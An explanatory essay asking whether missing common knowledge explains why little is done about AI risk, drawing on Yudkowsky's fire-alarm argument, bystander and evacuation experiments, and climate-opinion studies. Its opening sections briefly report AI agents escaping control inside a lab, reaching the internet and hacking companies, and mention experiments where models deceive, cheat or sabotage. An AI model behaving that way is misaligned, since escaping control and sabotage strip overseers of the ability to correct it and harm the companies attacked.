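# Is missing common knowledge the reason so little is done about AI risk?

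## What does it mean to say that common knowledge of AI risk is missing?

"AI risk" often means the possibility that people will lose control of AI systems more capable than they are, with results that could include human extinction. The most capable models come from a few companies called frontier labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The leading companies' stated goal is AI general enough to do anything a human can, according to *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to AI risk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the danger.

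The central worry is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its makers or users did not intend. Developers train a model on examples and rewards rather than programming its aims directly, and they judge what it has learned from its behaviour. A model can therefore pass its tests and still have learned aims they did not want. If it were also better than its overseers at planning and programming, they might find out too late to correct it.

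Some of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers give a model a reason or an opportunity to deceive, cheat or sabotage, and watch whether it does. Other evidence comes from models caught misbehaving when nobody was trying to provoke it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) lists recent cases. Starting in May 2026, AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped control inside OpenAI and got onto the internet, and in July they began hacking other companies.

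Warnings have been public for years. In May 2023, some of the most cited scientists in the field, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The labs went on building more capable models. One explanation is that many people are already worried but lack common knowledge of it, so each holds back because they cannot tell whether the others would join in or laugh. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made the best-known case for this view in a 2017 essay on why there is no fire alarm for advanced AI. The question became pressing in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower progress and, as Ferguson remarked in *AIpocalypse Now* (2026), nearly everyone suddenly agreed.

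### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

Yudkowsky started from real fire alarms. Smoke coming from under a door is fairly strong evidence of a fire. A ringing alarm is weaker evidence, and he could not remember ever leaving a building for one and finding a fire. Yet people leave when the alarm rings, while in a 1968 experiment most groups of students sat still as smoke filled the room. If people acted only on how likely a fire was, they would do the reverse. Yudkowsky concluded that the alarm works mainly by making it socially safe to leave. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else hears it, so anyone can get up without looking like a coward or a fool.

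Yudkowsky thought that people misread their own hesitation. Someone who watches the smoke and stays seated believes they are unsure about the fire, but in his view they are unsure about the other people in the room and what they will think. He made a similar point eight years later in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (2025), telling Albergotti that humans have a long history of not wanting to sound alarmist.

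Yudkowsky then argued that the only thing that would work as an alarm for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a person, is AGI itself. Even inventors misjudge how close they are. In 1901 Wilbur Wright said that powered flight was fifty years off, two years before he and his brother flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. People outside the leading project know even less. Expert forecasts also change with the wording of the question. In a survey Yudkowsky cited, the combined forecast of 352 machine-learning researchers gave a 50 percent chance of full automation within 121 years under one wording and within 44 years under another.

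Impressive achievements do not settle the matter, because anyone can say afterwards that the task was easier than it had looked. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, Yudkowsky took the result as evidence mostly about chess. He thought AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, was more significant, but granted that others could disagree. Prominent researchers said they would be convinced by signs such as seeing for themselves how to build AGI with the tools they had, but these signs would appear only when AGI was about to exist or already did.

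There will always be signs of danger from AI, and people will always be able to dispute them. In Yudkowsky's view, a person who waits for a clear alarm before acting will either never act or act too late to help much. He asked readers who think AGI has an even chance of arriving within a certain number of years, but find this too uncertain to act on, to imagine that everyone on Earth shared their estimate and agreed on the right policy for it. If acting would then feel very different, the uncertainty of the estimate wasn't the reason they hesitated.

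Yudkowsky's essay advised individuals, above all those deciding whether to start work on alignment, the problem of giving AI the aims its makers intend. It dealt more with when AGI would arrive than with how dangerous it would be. The claim that missing common knowledge explains the inaction of governments and companies goes further than the essay did. Yudkowsky came close to making that claim when he wrote that, if the alarm became common knowledge, the right response would probably no longer be neglected. Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, accepted that embarrassment slows people down but doubted that they wait for alarms at all, even in fires.

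### Common knowledge and what people confuse with it

The philosopher David Lewis gave the first full analysis of common knowledge in his 1969 book *Convention*, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001). The game theorist Robert Aumann independently defined it for two people in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976): both know something, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on.

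The definition extends to a group of any size. Let K¹(A) mean that every member knows a fact A. Let K²(A) mean that every member knows that K¹(A) holds, and let Kᵐ(A) mean that every member knows that Kᵐ⁻¹(A) holds. Then A is common knowledge in the group if Kᵐ(A) holds for every m. If only K¹(A) holds, the group has shared knowledge (philosophers also say "mutual knowledge"). Everyone knows A, but each member may think that nobody else does.

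No one can think through infinitely many levels, but on Lewis's account no one has to, because one public event can generate them all. Everyone has reason to believe that the event happened. The event also gives them reason to believe the fact in question, and to believe that everyone else has reason to believe the event happened. Lewis's account also requires people to know that they reason alike about the event, and so will draw the same conclusions from it.

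A fire bell meets that last condition, in Yudkowsky's account, because everyone takes it as a reason to leave. News that an AI agent hacked a company may not meet it. The hack itself can become common knowledge, but if some of the audience blames misalignment and the rest blames careless security, neither explanation does. Lewis later called the term "common knowledge" unfortunate, because what people "know" in this sense need not be true.

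Experiments suggest that ordinary people do roughly what Lewis described. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) ran two studies, reported in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, and concluded that people keep track of a few layers of who knows what, and treat an event that everybody witnessed as grounds for any number of further layers. Their participants sometimes inferred more mutual understanding than the facts justified.

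Suppose that two senators, Ruth and Omar, each read a lab's report that one of its models sabotaged a task. Both become privately worried but keep quiet, and each wrongly assumes that the other is unconcerned. Their assumptions are second-order beliefs, meaning beliefs about what other people believe. A group is in a state of pluralistic ignorance when most members privately hold a view but wrongly think that most of the others do not. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023) traces the concept to the social psychologist Floyd Allport and broadens it to include any systematic error about what one's peers think or feel.

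Now an aide tells each senator in confidence that the other is worried. This ends the pluralistic ignorance, and the senators have shared knowledge that both are worried. But Ruth does not know that Omar has heard about her, so she may still expect a blank look if she proposes a law. Then she says to him across a table, "We are both worried about this." Omar learns nothing new about AI or about Ruth's worry, but their worry is now common knowledge, because each has heard it said and has seen the other hear it. An email would have done less, because Ruth could not be sure that Omar had read it, and if he replied, he could not be sure that she had read the reply.

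A confidential poll could therefore correct people's mistakes about one another's views without creating common knowledge. People can also lack common knowledge without being mistaken, if they guess correctly what their colleagues think but are not sure enough to risk anything on that guess.

The claim that common knowledge of AI risk is missing should specify what is not commonly known. One candidate is that many serious people are worried, and that nobody who acts on the worry will look foolish. The Center for AI Safety had something like the first half of this in mind when it wrote that its statement on extinction risk was meant to create common knowledge of the growing number of experts and public figures who take the most severe risks seriously. The stronger claim that AI threatens humanity can hardly be a candidate, because a group has common knowledge of something only if every member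 accepts it, and prominent scientists do not all accept this claim. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* (2023) noted that Yann LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and led AI research at Meta at the time, had not signed the statement.

### How to test the claim

"Common knowledge is the bottleneck" is too loose to check until one says who would act and how. The action at issue here is binding rules, or coordinated restraint, in which rivals limit AI development together, each on the understanding that the others do so too. The people who would have to act are mainly officials, legislators and the heads of frontier labs, so common knowledge among researchers or voters counts only so far as it reaches them or puts pressure on them. If the claim is true, three things should hold:

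- (a) Many of these decision-makers are privately worried and underestimate how worried their peers are.
- (b) When they learn the truth about one another, they change what they do as well as what they say.
- (c) No other obstacle would have stopped them anyway.

People who hold something like this view have mostly offered anecdotes for the first part. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares described a dinner with an elected official where the boldest worry the other guests would voice was that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official answered that superintelligence might wipe out humanity, starting in as little as three years. Soares also reported that members of Congress had privately praised his and Yudkowsky's forthcoming book, but that none of them would yet endorse it publicly. These stories show private worry and public silence,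 but they don't show that the silent officials misjudge their colleagues' views. A politician may know what other politicians think and still keep quiet because of voters or donors.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not always give the same diagnosis. On the website of their 2025 book, in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, they suggest that the issue may look more niche and controversial than it is because there has been no proper public conversation about it. This diagnosis is close to pluralistic ignorance. In *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, on the same site, they write that the major impediment to people recognising the threat is getting them to understand it. People who do not understand the threat do not believe in it, so revealing their private views would only show that they are not worried.

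The claim also has a strong and a weak version. The strong version says that common knowledge is sufficient, so decision-makers will act once they have it. The weak version says only that it is necessary, so they won't act without it but may fail to act even with it. A danger that everyone openly recognised and nobody dealt with would be evidence against the strong version but not the weak one. Refuting the weak version would take a case in which governments or companies acted firmly while their members were still unsure what the others believed. Only the strong version requires that no other obstacle stands in the way. This is the hardest of the three requirements to check, because it concerns what people would have done if they had had common knowledge.

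The strong version is true by definition if common knowledge includes agreement on what to do and confidence that everyone else will do it. In Yudkowsky's thought experiment, everybody agrees on the policy as well as on the estimate. But reaching that agreement and confidence may be the hard part. A fair test has to exclude this definition, because the claim is informative only if the common knowledge covers the danger and the acceptability of acting on it, and leaves the remedy open.

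Other explanations of inaction make different predictions about what would follow an alarm that everyone recognised:

- Companies and states are in a race, an explanation that Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, calls common wisdom and questions; if it is right, leaders would voice concern and keep building until each could rely on the others to stop.
- People who fear AI disagree about which dangers matter and what to do, as Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) described, so an alarm would start a fight over remedies.
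- The costs of unsafe AI fall thinly on everybody while the profits go to a few firms, in which case public concern would rise after an alarm and organised lobbying would outlast it.
- Regulators lack the staff, expertise and legal powers to control frontier labs, and governments would respond to an alarm with rules that no one could enforce.
- People whose income or standing depends on AI have a motive to disbelieve in the danger, and would find reasons why the alarm did not apply to their own work.

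## Do people wait for an alarm before acting on danger?

Yudkowsky's account of fire alarms relies heavily on the 1968 smoke experiment, which he took to show that people who notice a danger around others wait to act until a public signal makes it acceptable. Psychologists have since run many experiments on bystanders and a few on fire alarms, and the results support only part of his account.

### The smoke-filled room

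In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, the social psychologists Latané and Darley (1968) piped white smoke through a vent into a room where people were filling in questionnaires. Of the participants who sat alone, 75 percent reported the smoke, compared with only 10 percent of those who sat with two actors told to ignore it.

There were also eight groups of three ordinary participants. If each person had a 75 percent chance of reporting the smoke, whatever the others did, someone would have reported it in over 98 percent of such groups (1 − 0.25³). Someone reported it in only three of the eight, or 38 percent. Of the 24 people, one reported it in the first four minutes, before the room became noticeably unpleasant, and two more reported it later.

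One explanation is that people suspect a fire but act calm because they would be embarrassed to look frightened. The other, which Latané and Darley preferred according to Grace, is that people who cannot tell smoke from steam look at one another, see that everyone is calm, and conclude that it is harmless. In this second explanation, nobody needs to hide anything.

The two explanations call for different remedies. Someone who is embarrassed to leave needs to know how the others will judge them, and common knowledge that leaving is acceptable would help. Someone who doesn't believe there is a fire because they misread the others' calm needs better information, and one companion saying "that's smoke" might be enough.

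Latané and Darley asked the people who had not reported the smoke what they had thought it was. All of them said they had rejected the idea of a fire. Many suggested steam or air-conditioning vapour, and two thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer the questionnaire honestly. This fits the second explanation, but people suppressing their fear might tell themselves the same things. Almost all also claimed to have paid little or no attention to the others in the room, which the results contradict. Their own reports therefore cannot settle which explanation is right.

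Embarrassment cannot be the only cause of such inaction. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, people were slower to react to an emergency when they knew others were aware of it too, even though the others could not see how they reacted. A common explanation is diffusion of responsibility, in which each person feels less need to act because someone else might.

Grace also suggested that the pressure may be to do what others do rather than to hide fear, since people find it hard to do many things in front of a crowd that don't look fearful, such as wearing a cape or being the first to dance. If so, the same pressure could push people towards caution once caution is normal. Grace further argued that the groups that stayed put were correct, since there was no fire, and that an experiment with a false danger cannot show that groups underreact to real ones.

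### Bystanders in later research

The basic finding has held up, though the effect is smaller than the 1968 figures suggest. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from over 7,700 participants. On average, the presence of others reduced helping by a modest 0.35 standard deviations. The effect was weaker when the situation looked dangerous, when the bystanders knew one another, and when they were ordinary participants rather than actors told to do nothing.

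In an earlier experiment by Fischer, having company deterred people from helping much less when the danger was greater. Participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When the man was small and thin, 50 percent of those who were alone went to help, against 6 percent of those who had company, as the magazine The Psychologist reported. When he was large, the figures were 44 and 40 percent. Fischer and colleagues think that people recognise dangerous emergencies faster and more clearly. AI risk is more like the smoke, because people disagree about whether there is an emergency at all.

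*Would I be Helped?*, by Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, examined security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander tried to calm the conflict or help a victim in 90.9 percent of them. On average, 16 bystanders were present and nearly four stepped in. Help was more likely when more bystanders were present.

This does not contradict the 1968 result. Philpot and colleagues pointed out that they had not tested whether each person becomes less likely to help when others are present. Someone in a crowd can be likely to help even when most people in it do nothing. For example, if each of 16 people had a 15 percent chance of stepping in, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.85¹⁶, or about 93 percent.

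That is reassuring for the victim of an assault, who may need only one or two people to help, but less so for AI. Many people have already spoken up about AI, including some of the best-known scientists in the field. Their warnings cannot restrain the industry unless the people with power over it act on them.

### What a real alarm does

Yudkowsky's account predicts that people will leave when an alarm rings, even if they would have sat through smoke. Kinateder and Warren (2016), in *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments*, came close to testing this. They told participants that the study was about visual attention, then set off a fire alarm ten minutes into the task. In the real-world version of the experiment, 17 of the 25 people who were alone left, as did 23 of the 25 who saw an actor beside them walk out. Only 3 of 25 left when the actor glanced at the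 alarm and went on working.

When participants were alone, 68 percent left, compared with 12 percent of those with an actor who stayed passive. These figures are close to the 75 and 10 percent who reported the smoke in 1968. The alarm was loud and participants could see that the actor had noticed it, so it was about as public as a signal between two people can be, yet most participants with the actor still didn't leave.

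Adetooto, Woo and colleagues found the same pattern in *Physiological Arousal or Social Influence* (2026), with 22 people and an alarm of about 100 decibels. The companion's actions predicted whether a participant left, while heart rate, skin temperature and sweating did not. This does not support Hortensius and de Gelder's (2018) theory that bystanders freeze out of personal distress, but the experiment was too small to rule it out.

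The fairest test of Yudkowsky's claim would put several ordinary people in a room with an alarm, and neither experiment did that. One person might get up and the others might follow, whereas an actor instructed to stay will stay whatever the others do.

People are slow to leave real buildings too. For *Time Delay to Start Evacuating Upon Hearing a Fire Alarm*, Proulx (1994) filmed drills in four apartment buildings whose residents knew a drill would take place that week. Most of those who heard the alarm started to leave after about two and a half minutes, but delays ranged from 30 seconds to over 24 minutes. Van der Wal, a researcher who has studied hundreds of evacuation videos, reported in TU Delft's *safety first evacuating with common sense* that many people who hear an alarm without a clear message do nothing at first and look at one another.

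Some of them may not know what the sound means. Canada's building code has required a particular pattern of beeps since 1995, and the international standard defines that pattern as unequivocally meaning "evacuate the building immediately", according to IRC, a Canadian institute for construction research. When Proulx and a colleague tested the public, few people recognised it (*Study Shows Low Public Recognition of the Temporal-Three Evacuation Signal*, 2001). A signal cannot create common knowledge that it is time to leave if people do not know what it means.

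### Grace's case against the fire alarm

Grace's 2021 essay *Beyond fire alarms* is the most detailed critique of Yudkowsky's argument. Grace first claimed that people often ignore alarms. Her evidence was a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment with an alarm added, a second filmed experiment, and a collection of tweets, some of which may have been about drills. Research on evacuation is better evidence for this claim than the tweets are.

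Her next claim was that alarms work mostly by other means than common knowledge. If people know that others sometimes sit through alarms, then nobody who hears one can be certain that everyone present thinks it is acceptable to leave. The doubt spreads upwards, because nobody can be certain that the others are certain either. Grace suggested several things that an alarm might do instead:

- It gives people something neutral to point to. A person who gets up because they smell smoke is relying on their own judgement, and may look foolish. A person who gets up because of an alarm is not.
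- It carries the authority of whoever installed it. Students leave a dormitory because they are supposed to, and because staying would mean trouble with the university. In the second filmed experiment, people sat through the alarm but moved readily when someone in a vest told them to.
- It makes staying unpleasant, so that even a person who isn't afraid has a reason to go.
- It wakes people who are asleep, or reaches those who are too far away to see the fire.

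Grace acknowledged that these are mostly guesses from everyday experience and that common knowledge might play some part. But they change what to look for in the case of AI, because an excuse or a piece of neutral evidence can help one person a little without everybody knowing about it. Grace thought there was already plenty of such evidence about AI in 2021, including a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance of an outcome about as bad as the destruction of the world.

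She also noticed that people build fire alarms and decide in advance what to do when they ring. People write evacuation rules when there is no fire, so they have no reason to feel embarrassed about being cautious. An institution could do the same for AI by deciding how to respond to a warning sign before it appears, though it might choose the wrong sign.

Grace's third claim was that people have taken many risks seriously without any single alarm. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that the evidence for damage to the ozone layer was strong, and several countries then banned some uses of the chemicals responsible. But the report came about because a smaller group had already become worried and looked into the problem. The 1975 Asilomar conference on the dangers of genetic engineering also followed a gradual build-up of concern, which began with a few scientists and met opposition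 from others until the end. The bombing of Hiroshima was a very clear signal, yet Japan had not surrendered three days later, when the United States bombed Nagasaki.

She ends her case by describing how groups become worried. Someone asks whether anyone else can smell something. Another person thinks it might be smoke, and a third goes to look. Each person who speaks makes it less embarrassing for the next, and eventually those who are worried form a group whose members approve of one another. By then, people who stay out may fear looking like members of the wrong camp more than they fear looking scared.

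The process can also run backwards. Grace once heard a very loud bang while standing in a city square with colleagues. They joked about bombs and the conversation moved on, but Grace stayed worried and searched for news on her phone.

### How well groups do without one

The best reply came from a commenter on Grace's post, who accepted that most risks have no natural alarm and argued that this is the problem. Ways of creating common knowledge are hard to set up, so one would expect them to be rare even if groups could not act in time without them. The commenter saw little evidence that people coordinate well before a disaster without such a mechanism, and listed failures including the Chernobyl and Challenger disasters, COVID-19 and global warming.

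The reply exposes a gap in Grace's argument, which shows that concern can grow without an alarm but not that it grows fast enough. Grace conceded that the usual process was not obviously up to the challenge. Ozone and genetic engineering are encouraging examples, but they are only two cases that Grace picked, so they may not be typical.

The commenter's list does not show that missing common knowledge caused the disasters. The night before the Challenger space shuttle launched in 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets argued on a conference call that it was too cold to fly. Their managers and NASA officials heard the objection together, and the launch went ahead. The people who decided knew that the others had heard the warning too, but they did not all agree that it was right, or they were unwilling to accept a delay.

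Grace's successes also seem to be weaker evidence against the idea of common knowledge when we consider that they ended in conferences and official reports. A conference brings the people concerned into one room, and an official report gives everyone the same document to cite. Either can do some of what Lewis required of a public event, even if no accident or discovery prompted it. Grace came close to this view herself. She thought Stephen Hawking's warning about AI was more like a fire alarm than AlphaGo was, because new AI systems worry some people and not others. Even if Yudkowsky is right that no technical result will settle the argument, he may be wrong that nothing short of AGI could serve as an alarm.

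The evidence so far suggests that people can act on danger without an alarm and can fail to act when there is one. There is better support for Yudkowsky's more basic observation that people facing an ambiguous danger take their cue from those around them, often without realising it. A calm companion can keep someone from responding to smoke or a siren.

### From a room to a company or a state

Even that observation concerns individuals, most of them strangers whose only task was to fill in forms. Companies and governments can pay people to investigate whether a danger is real. A safety team has less reason to be embarrassed when it finds a danger, since finding dangers is its job. The heads of the leading labs also know one another, and the bystander effect was weaker in experiments when the participants knew one another.

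Other differences make action harder. Everyone in the 1968 room could see the same smoke, but a lab can see how its unreleased models behave and keep the results secret. Outsiders may then be calm because they have no evidence, and social reassurance would not change that. The lab may also want to look calm to keep its investors happy or regulators away, whereas the students were not trying to mislead anyone for gain.

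The largest difference is that a lab has less to gain and more to lose by stopping than a student has by leaving. A student who walks out of a burning building is safe even if everyone else stays, and gives up only a questionnaire. A lab that stops building more capable models gives up revenue and its place in the race, and it still isn't safe, because a rival may build the dangerous system anyway. It could believe in the danger, feel no embarrassment and know that its rivals agreed, and still not want to stop first. No version of the smoke experiment gave participants a reason like that to stay.

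The experiments apply best to people inside these organisations, such as an official who wonders whether to mention extinction at a meeting, or an engineer whose colleagues seem relaxed about a worrying test result. Their situation is much like the students', and one colleague who speaks first could make a difference. But embarrassment is only one possible reason for them to stay silent. The official also has to think about a party and voters, and the engineer about a salary and perhaps shares in the company.

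## Does learning that others agree make people act?

If the official and the engineer stay silent because they misjudge their colleagues, telling them what their colleagues think should change what they do. Researchers have tested this on other subjects, most often climate change. They find an opinion that is more common than people believe, tell only some participants how many people hold it, and compare what the two groups do.

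A practice can continue after most people have stopped believing in it if they don't know that others have stopped too. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* describes a 1931 study in which most white members of American college fraternities said privately that they had no objection to admitting students from racial minorities. Most kept voting to exclude those students because they thought most other members objected.

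### How badly people misjudge one another

Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022), in *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, asked 6,119 American adults to guess what percentage of Americans supported four major climate policies. Polls with the same wording put support at 66 to 80 percent, but the average guesses were 37 to 43 percent. For a carbon tax, polled support was 67 percent and the average guess was 37 percent. Both Democrats and Republicans guessed too low, and people with doctorates were about as far off as people without a high-school diploma.

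*What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* (Geiger, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 3,653 people in 11 countries. In every country, participants on average underestimated the share of their fellow citizens who believe that humans are at least partly causing climate change. The error ranged from 7.5 percentage points in Indonesia to 20.8 in Brazil.

The mistake is larger when the question is about money. The Global Climate Change Survey asked people in 125 countries whether they would give 1 percent of their household income every month to fight global warming. Worldwide, 69 percent said yes, but on average people guessed that 43 percent would. Geiger and colleagues analysed 55 of those countries and found that people underestimated the share by 28 points on average, ranging from 11 in the United Kingdom to 43 in Bosnia and Herzegovina.

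People make such errors partly because they judge a group by its most visible members. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* cites research on prisons in which the guards and inmates with the most hardline views were the most likely to act as spokesmen, so everyone else thought their own side was more hardline than it was. People who deny climate change likewise get more media attention than their numbers justify.

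But part of the gap may come from the way people estimate percentages. *Correcting climate 'misperceptions' may not boost climate action* (Milligan, 2026) describes five experiments in Germany and the United States by Kevin Tiede and colleagues, in which people guessed too low when the true share was large and too high when it was small. Someone who is unsure and guesses a middling number will make both errors without having any particular view of their neighbours. Geiger and colleagues' results from China fit this pattern. Participants had to divide 100 percent among five opinions. They underestimated the largest group, which was really 64 percent, by about 29 points and overestimated a group that was really 23 percent by about 17 points.

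The American results can't be fully explained by people guessing near 50 percent to be safe, because the average guesses were well below that. So Americans do seem to think that supporters of these policies are a minority.

The size of the gap also depends on which poll the researchers treat as the truth. In *Information on public opinion has lasting effects on second-order climate beliefs*, Barnfield, Szewach and colleagues asked Germans what percentage of their fellow citizens would agree that the government should tax aviation fuel. The median guess was 53 percent. In an earlier German poll, 73 percent had called such a tax a rather good idea, which would make the guess 20 points too low. But only 60 percent of participants agreed with the study's own statement, which makes the guess about 7 points too low. For the other four statements in the study, the median guess was slightly too high.

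People also make the opposite error and overestimate how many others will act. In one of Tiede's experiments, 37 percent of participants said they were willing to donate 1 percent of their household income to the conservation charity WWF, and their average guess of how many would say so was slightly lower, at 34 percent. Only 4 percent then donated, but the average guess was 23 percent.

### What happens when people learn the truth

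The Global Climate Change Survey found that people who expected more of their fellow citizens to pay to fight climate change were more willing to pay themselves. For each extra percentage point in a respondent's guess of how many others would pay, the respondent's own chance of saying yes was 0.46 points higher. If the guess caused the willingness, closing the 26-point gap between the average guess and the true share would make about another 12 percent of the world's population willing to pay. But the cause could also run the other way, since people who are willing to pay may assume that others are like them.

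Experiments can separate the two, and most of them have found little effect. Geiger and colleagues showed half of their participants the true share of people in their country who think that humans contribute to climate change. Participants who already believed this themselves became no more willing to change how they live, or to want their government to make climate change a priority. Their willingness to tell strangers what they thought rose by an estimated 0.05 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of the group to about the 52nd percentile, but the 90 percent interval ran from −0.02 to 0.11, so the effect may have been zero.

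Geiger and colleagues checked whether participants were ignoring the figure by asking 219 people in Brazil to guess the share, which was actually 88 percent. Climate believers who had seen the figure guessed 73 percent on average, compared with 64 percent for those who had not. Seeing the figure moved their guesses towards the truth, though they still didn't quite accept it.

Barnfield and colleagues found that corrected beliefs can last. Shortly before the 2021 German election, they showed about half of 2,801 participants a page of poll results on climate policy. Two weeks later, this group's estimates of public support for most of the policies were still 2 to 3 points higher than the rest's. Among participants who had started with the lowest estimates for a carbon tax, the difference was about 8 points. Seeing the poll results hardly changed participants' own opinions and plans, though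 it briefly made them think parliament was more likely to pass such laws.

Neither of those experiments measured what people did, but Tiede's did. Participants who read that 68 percent of people were willing to give 1 percent of their income said they were more willing to give, but when they had the chance, they donated no more than other participants. *Rethinking pluralistic ignorance*, an earlier version of the study, also reports that the correction partly affected what people said about donating but not what they gave.

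There are exceptions. The Nation (2025) described an American experiment in which participants guessed that 61 percent of people thought citizens should try to fight the climate crisis. Learning that the figure was 79 percent raised donations by $16 per person when participants then divided a sum of money. This message may have been more relevant to the decision to donate because it was about what people ought to do rather than what they believed. *Conformity to social norm interventions is not amplified in tighter nations*, a study of several kinds of message, found that correcting such errors slightly raised support for climate policy in countries that tolerate departures from social norms, but not in stricter ones.

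Telling people how many others agree can also backfire. In *Pluralistic ignorance and climate policies*, Galdikiene, Jaraite and Kajackaite (2026) told people how many others supported a carbon tax. Those who had guessed too low gave no more to charity, while those who had guessed too high gave less. However, the information made participants willing to attend a discussion of climate policy with their peers for a smaller payment.

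### When the truth did change behaviour

The best evidence that a correction can change behaviour comes from Saudi Arabia, where husbands commonly make the final decision about whether their wives take a job. For *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott brought 500 young married men to a hotel in Riyadh in groups of about 30 from the same area. On average, each man knew half of the others in his group. In an anonymous survey, 87 percent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but about three-quarters underestimated how many others in their group had agreed.

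The researchers then showed half of the men the true figure for their group. Every man chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches women with jobs. Among those who had not seen the figure, 23 percent chose the service. Seeing it raised the share by 9 percentage points, and the whole increase came from men who had underestimated the figure.

Three to five months later, the researchers telephoned the men. Of the wives whose husbands had seen the figure, 16 percent had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 percent of the other wives. Six percent had been to an interview, compared with 1 percent of the others. The study was too small to show whether more of them had found work.

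In another experiment, a Saudi survey company offered about 300 women a day's work, either telephoning from home or interviewing people in shopping malls for 20 percent more pay. The company told some of them that 82 percent of young married men supported women working outside the home. Of the women who heard this, 33 percent chose the malls, compared with 18 percent of those who did not.

These corrections did not depend on a large misperception. The men in Riyadh who supported women's work had guessed only about 7 points too low on average, while Americans were around 30 points out on a carbon tax. Bursztyn and colleagues also found the correction just as effective among men who already supported women's work. This suggests it mainly made men less afraid of disapproval, rather than changing their minds about whether women should work.

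The result may not extend to every question about women's work. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a later survey of students in Riyadh, largely confirmed that people underestimate support for women working, but found a markedly different pattern in answers about how their work affects the family.

### Why the results differ

A Saudi couple can act on the information alone, without anyone else changing what they do. Suppose a job is worth 100 to the household, and the husband subtracts 3 for each neighbour he thinks disapproves. If he thinks 40 disapprove, he subtracts 120, which is more than the job is worth, and says no. If he learns that only 13 disapprove, he subtracts 39 and says yes.

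Climate change is different because a stable climate is a public good, which people enjoy whether or not they helped pay for it. Suppose someone can spend 100 on cutting emissions, and the cut is worth 1 to them and 1 to each of a million other people. The cut is worth far more than it costs, but the person who pays for it loses 99. Learning that the other million are worried too does not change that loss.

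Many people will contribute to a public good if they expect others to do the same, but a poll about beliefs is weak evidence of what others will do. In Tiede's experiment, 4 percent had donated, so telling people the true figure would be unlikely to encourage them to give.

The climate experiments also mostly measured decisions that nobody would see. Someone answering an anonymous survey has no reason to fear embarrassment, so learning that others agree can't reduce that fear. A wife's job, by contrast, is visible to the neighbours. Two of the climate outcomes that did seem to improve, telling strangers one's opinion and going to a discussion with peers, were also public. The evidence for both is thin, but it fits the idea that learning about a hidden majority helps when fear of disapproval holds people back.

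All of these experiments gave participants the figures separately, so none created common knowledge. The Saudi men changed their decisions anyway, so common knowledge is not always necessary. The experiments do not show whether a public announcement would have a larger effect on actions that need many people to join in. A Stanford researcher not involved in Tiede's work told Milligan that people may need to experience a norm rather than just hear about it, and that visible acts such as protests might have more influence than private donations.

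### What this means for AI

Pollsters have often asked people what they think about AI, but seldom what they think other people think about its risks. Without both answers, nobody can tell whether there is a hidden majority. The stories Soares told about worried politicians are therefore still among the main evidence for one in government.

Climate research at least shows that officials can underestimate how much others support action. *Beliefs about Climate Beliefs* (Mildenberger and Tingley, 2019) found that political and intellectual elites in the United States and China underestimated support for climate action, as the public did. Sparkman and colleagues cite a study in which many congressional staff underestimated how popular limits on carbon pollution were in their own districts. e-mc2.gr's *Underestimating support for climate action limits political decision making, study says* reports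 a similar error among 191 delegates to the UN Environment Assembly. But the staff and the delegates misjudged the public, whereas the claim about AI is that officials misjudge one another.

A useful survey of legislators, AI researchers or staff at frontier labs would have to do several things:

- Ask respondents whether they think a specific danger is serious, such as people losing control of AI within ten years, and then ask how many of their colleagues would give the same answer to the same question.
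- Ask what they would do, such as vote for a licensing law or slow a project if rivals did, and what they expect their colleagues would do.
- Ask what would happen to someone who openly said they were worried, to find out whether they fear their colleagues, voters, donors or employers.
- Let people answer without exposing themselves. Bursztyn and colleagues did this by giving some men a list of policy statements and asking only how many they agreed with. Other men got the same list with the statement about women's work added. The difference between the average counts showed how many agreed with that statement, but nobody had to admit it.
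- Reveal the results privately to some groups and read them aloud to others, then compare later speeches, votes and decisions. This would show whether common knowledge adds anything to a private correction.

If worried legislators overestimate how many colleagues share their concern, publishing the survey results might discourage them, as learning the true figure discouraged some of the donors in the carbon-tax experiment.

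It also matters whose views people learn about. Barnfield and colleagues describe an experiment by Mildenberger and Tingley in which Americans became more supportive of a climate agreement with China after learning that 98 percent of Chinese people believed global warming was happening. The Americans may have taken this as a sign that China would support the agreement. Similarly, a lab deciding whether to slow down would learn more from its rivals' intentions than from a poll of its own staff.

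The Saudi experiments suggest that if officials and engineers underestimate their colleagues' concern, telling them the truth could lead more of them to speak up, provided that they fear their colleagues' disapproval. Telling them would probably do much less to make a lab stop building more capable models while its rivals could continue.

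## Why does evidence of misalignment persuade some and not others?

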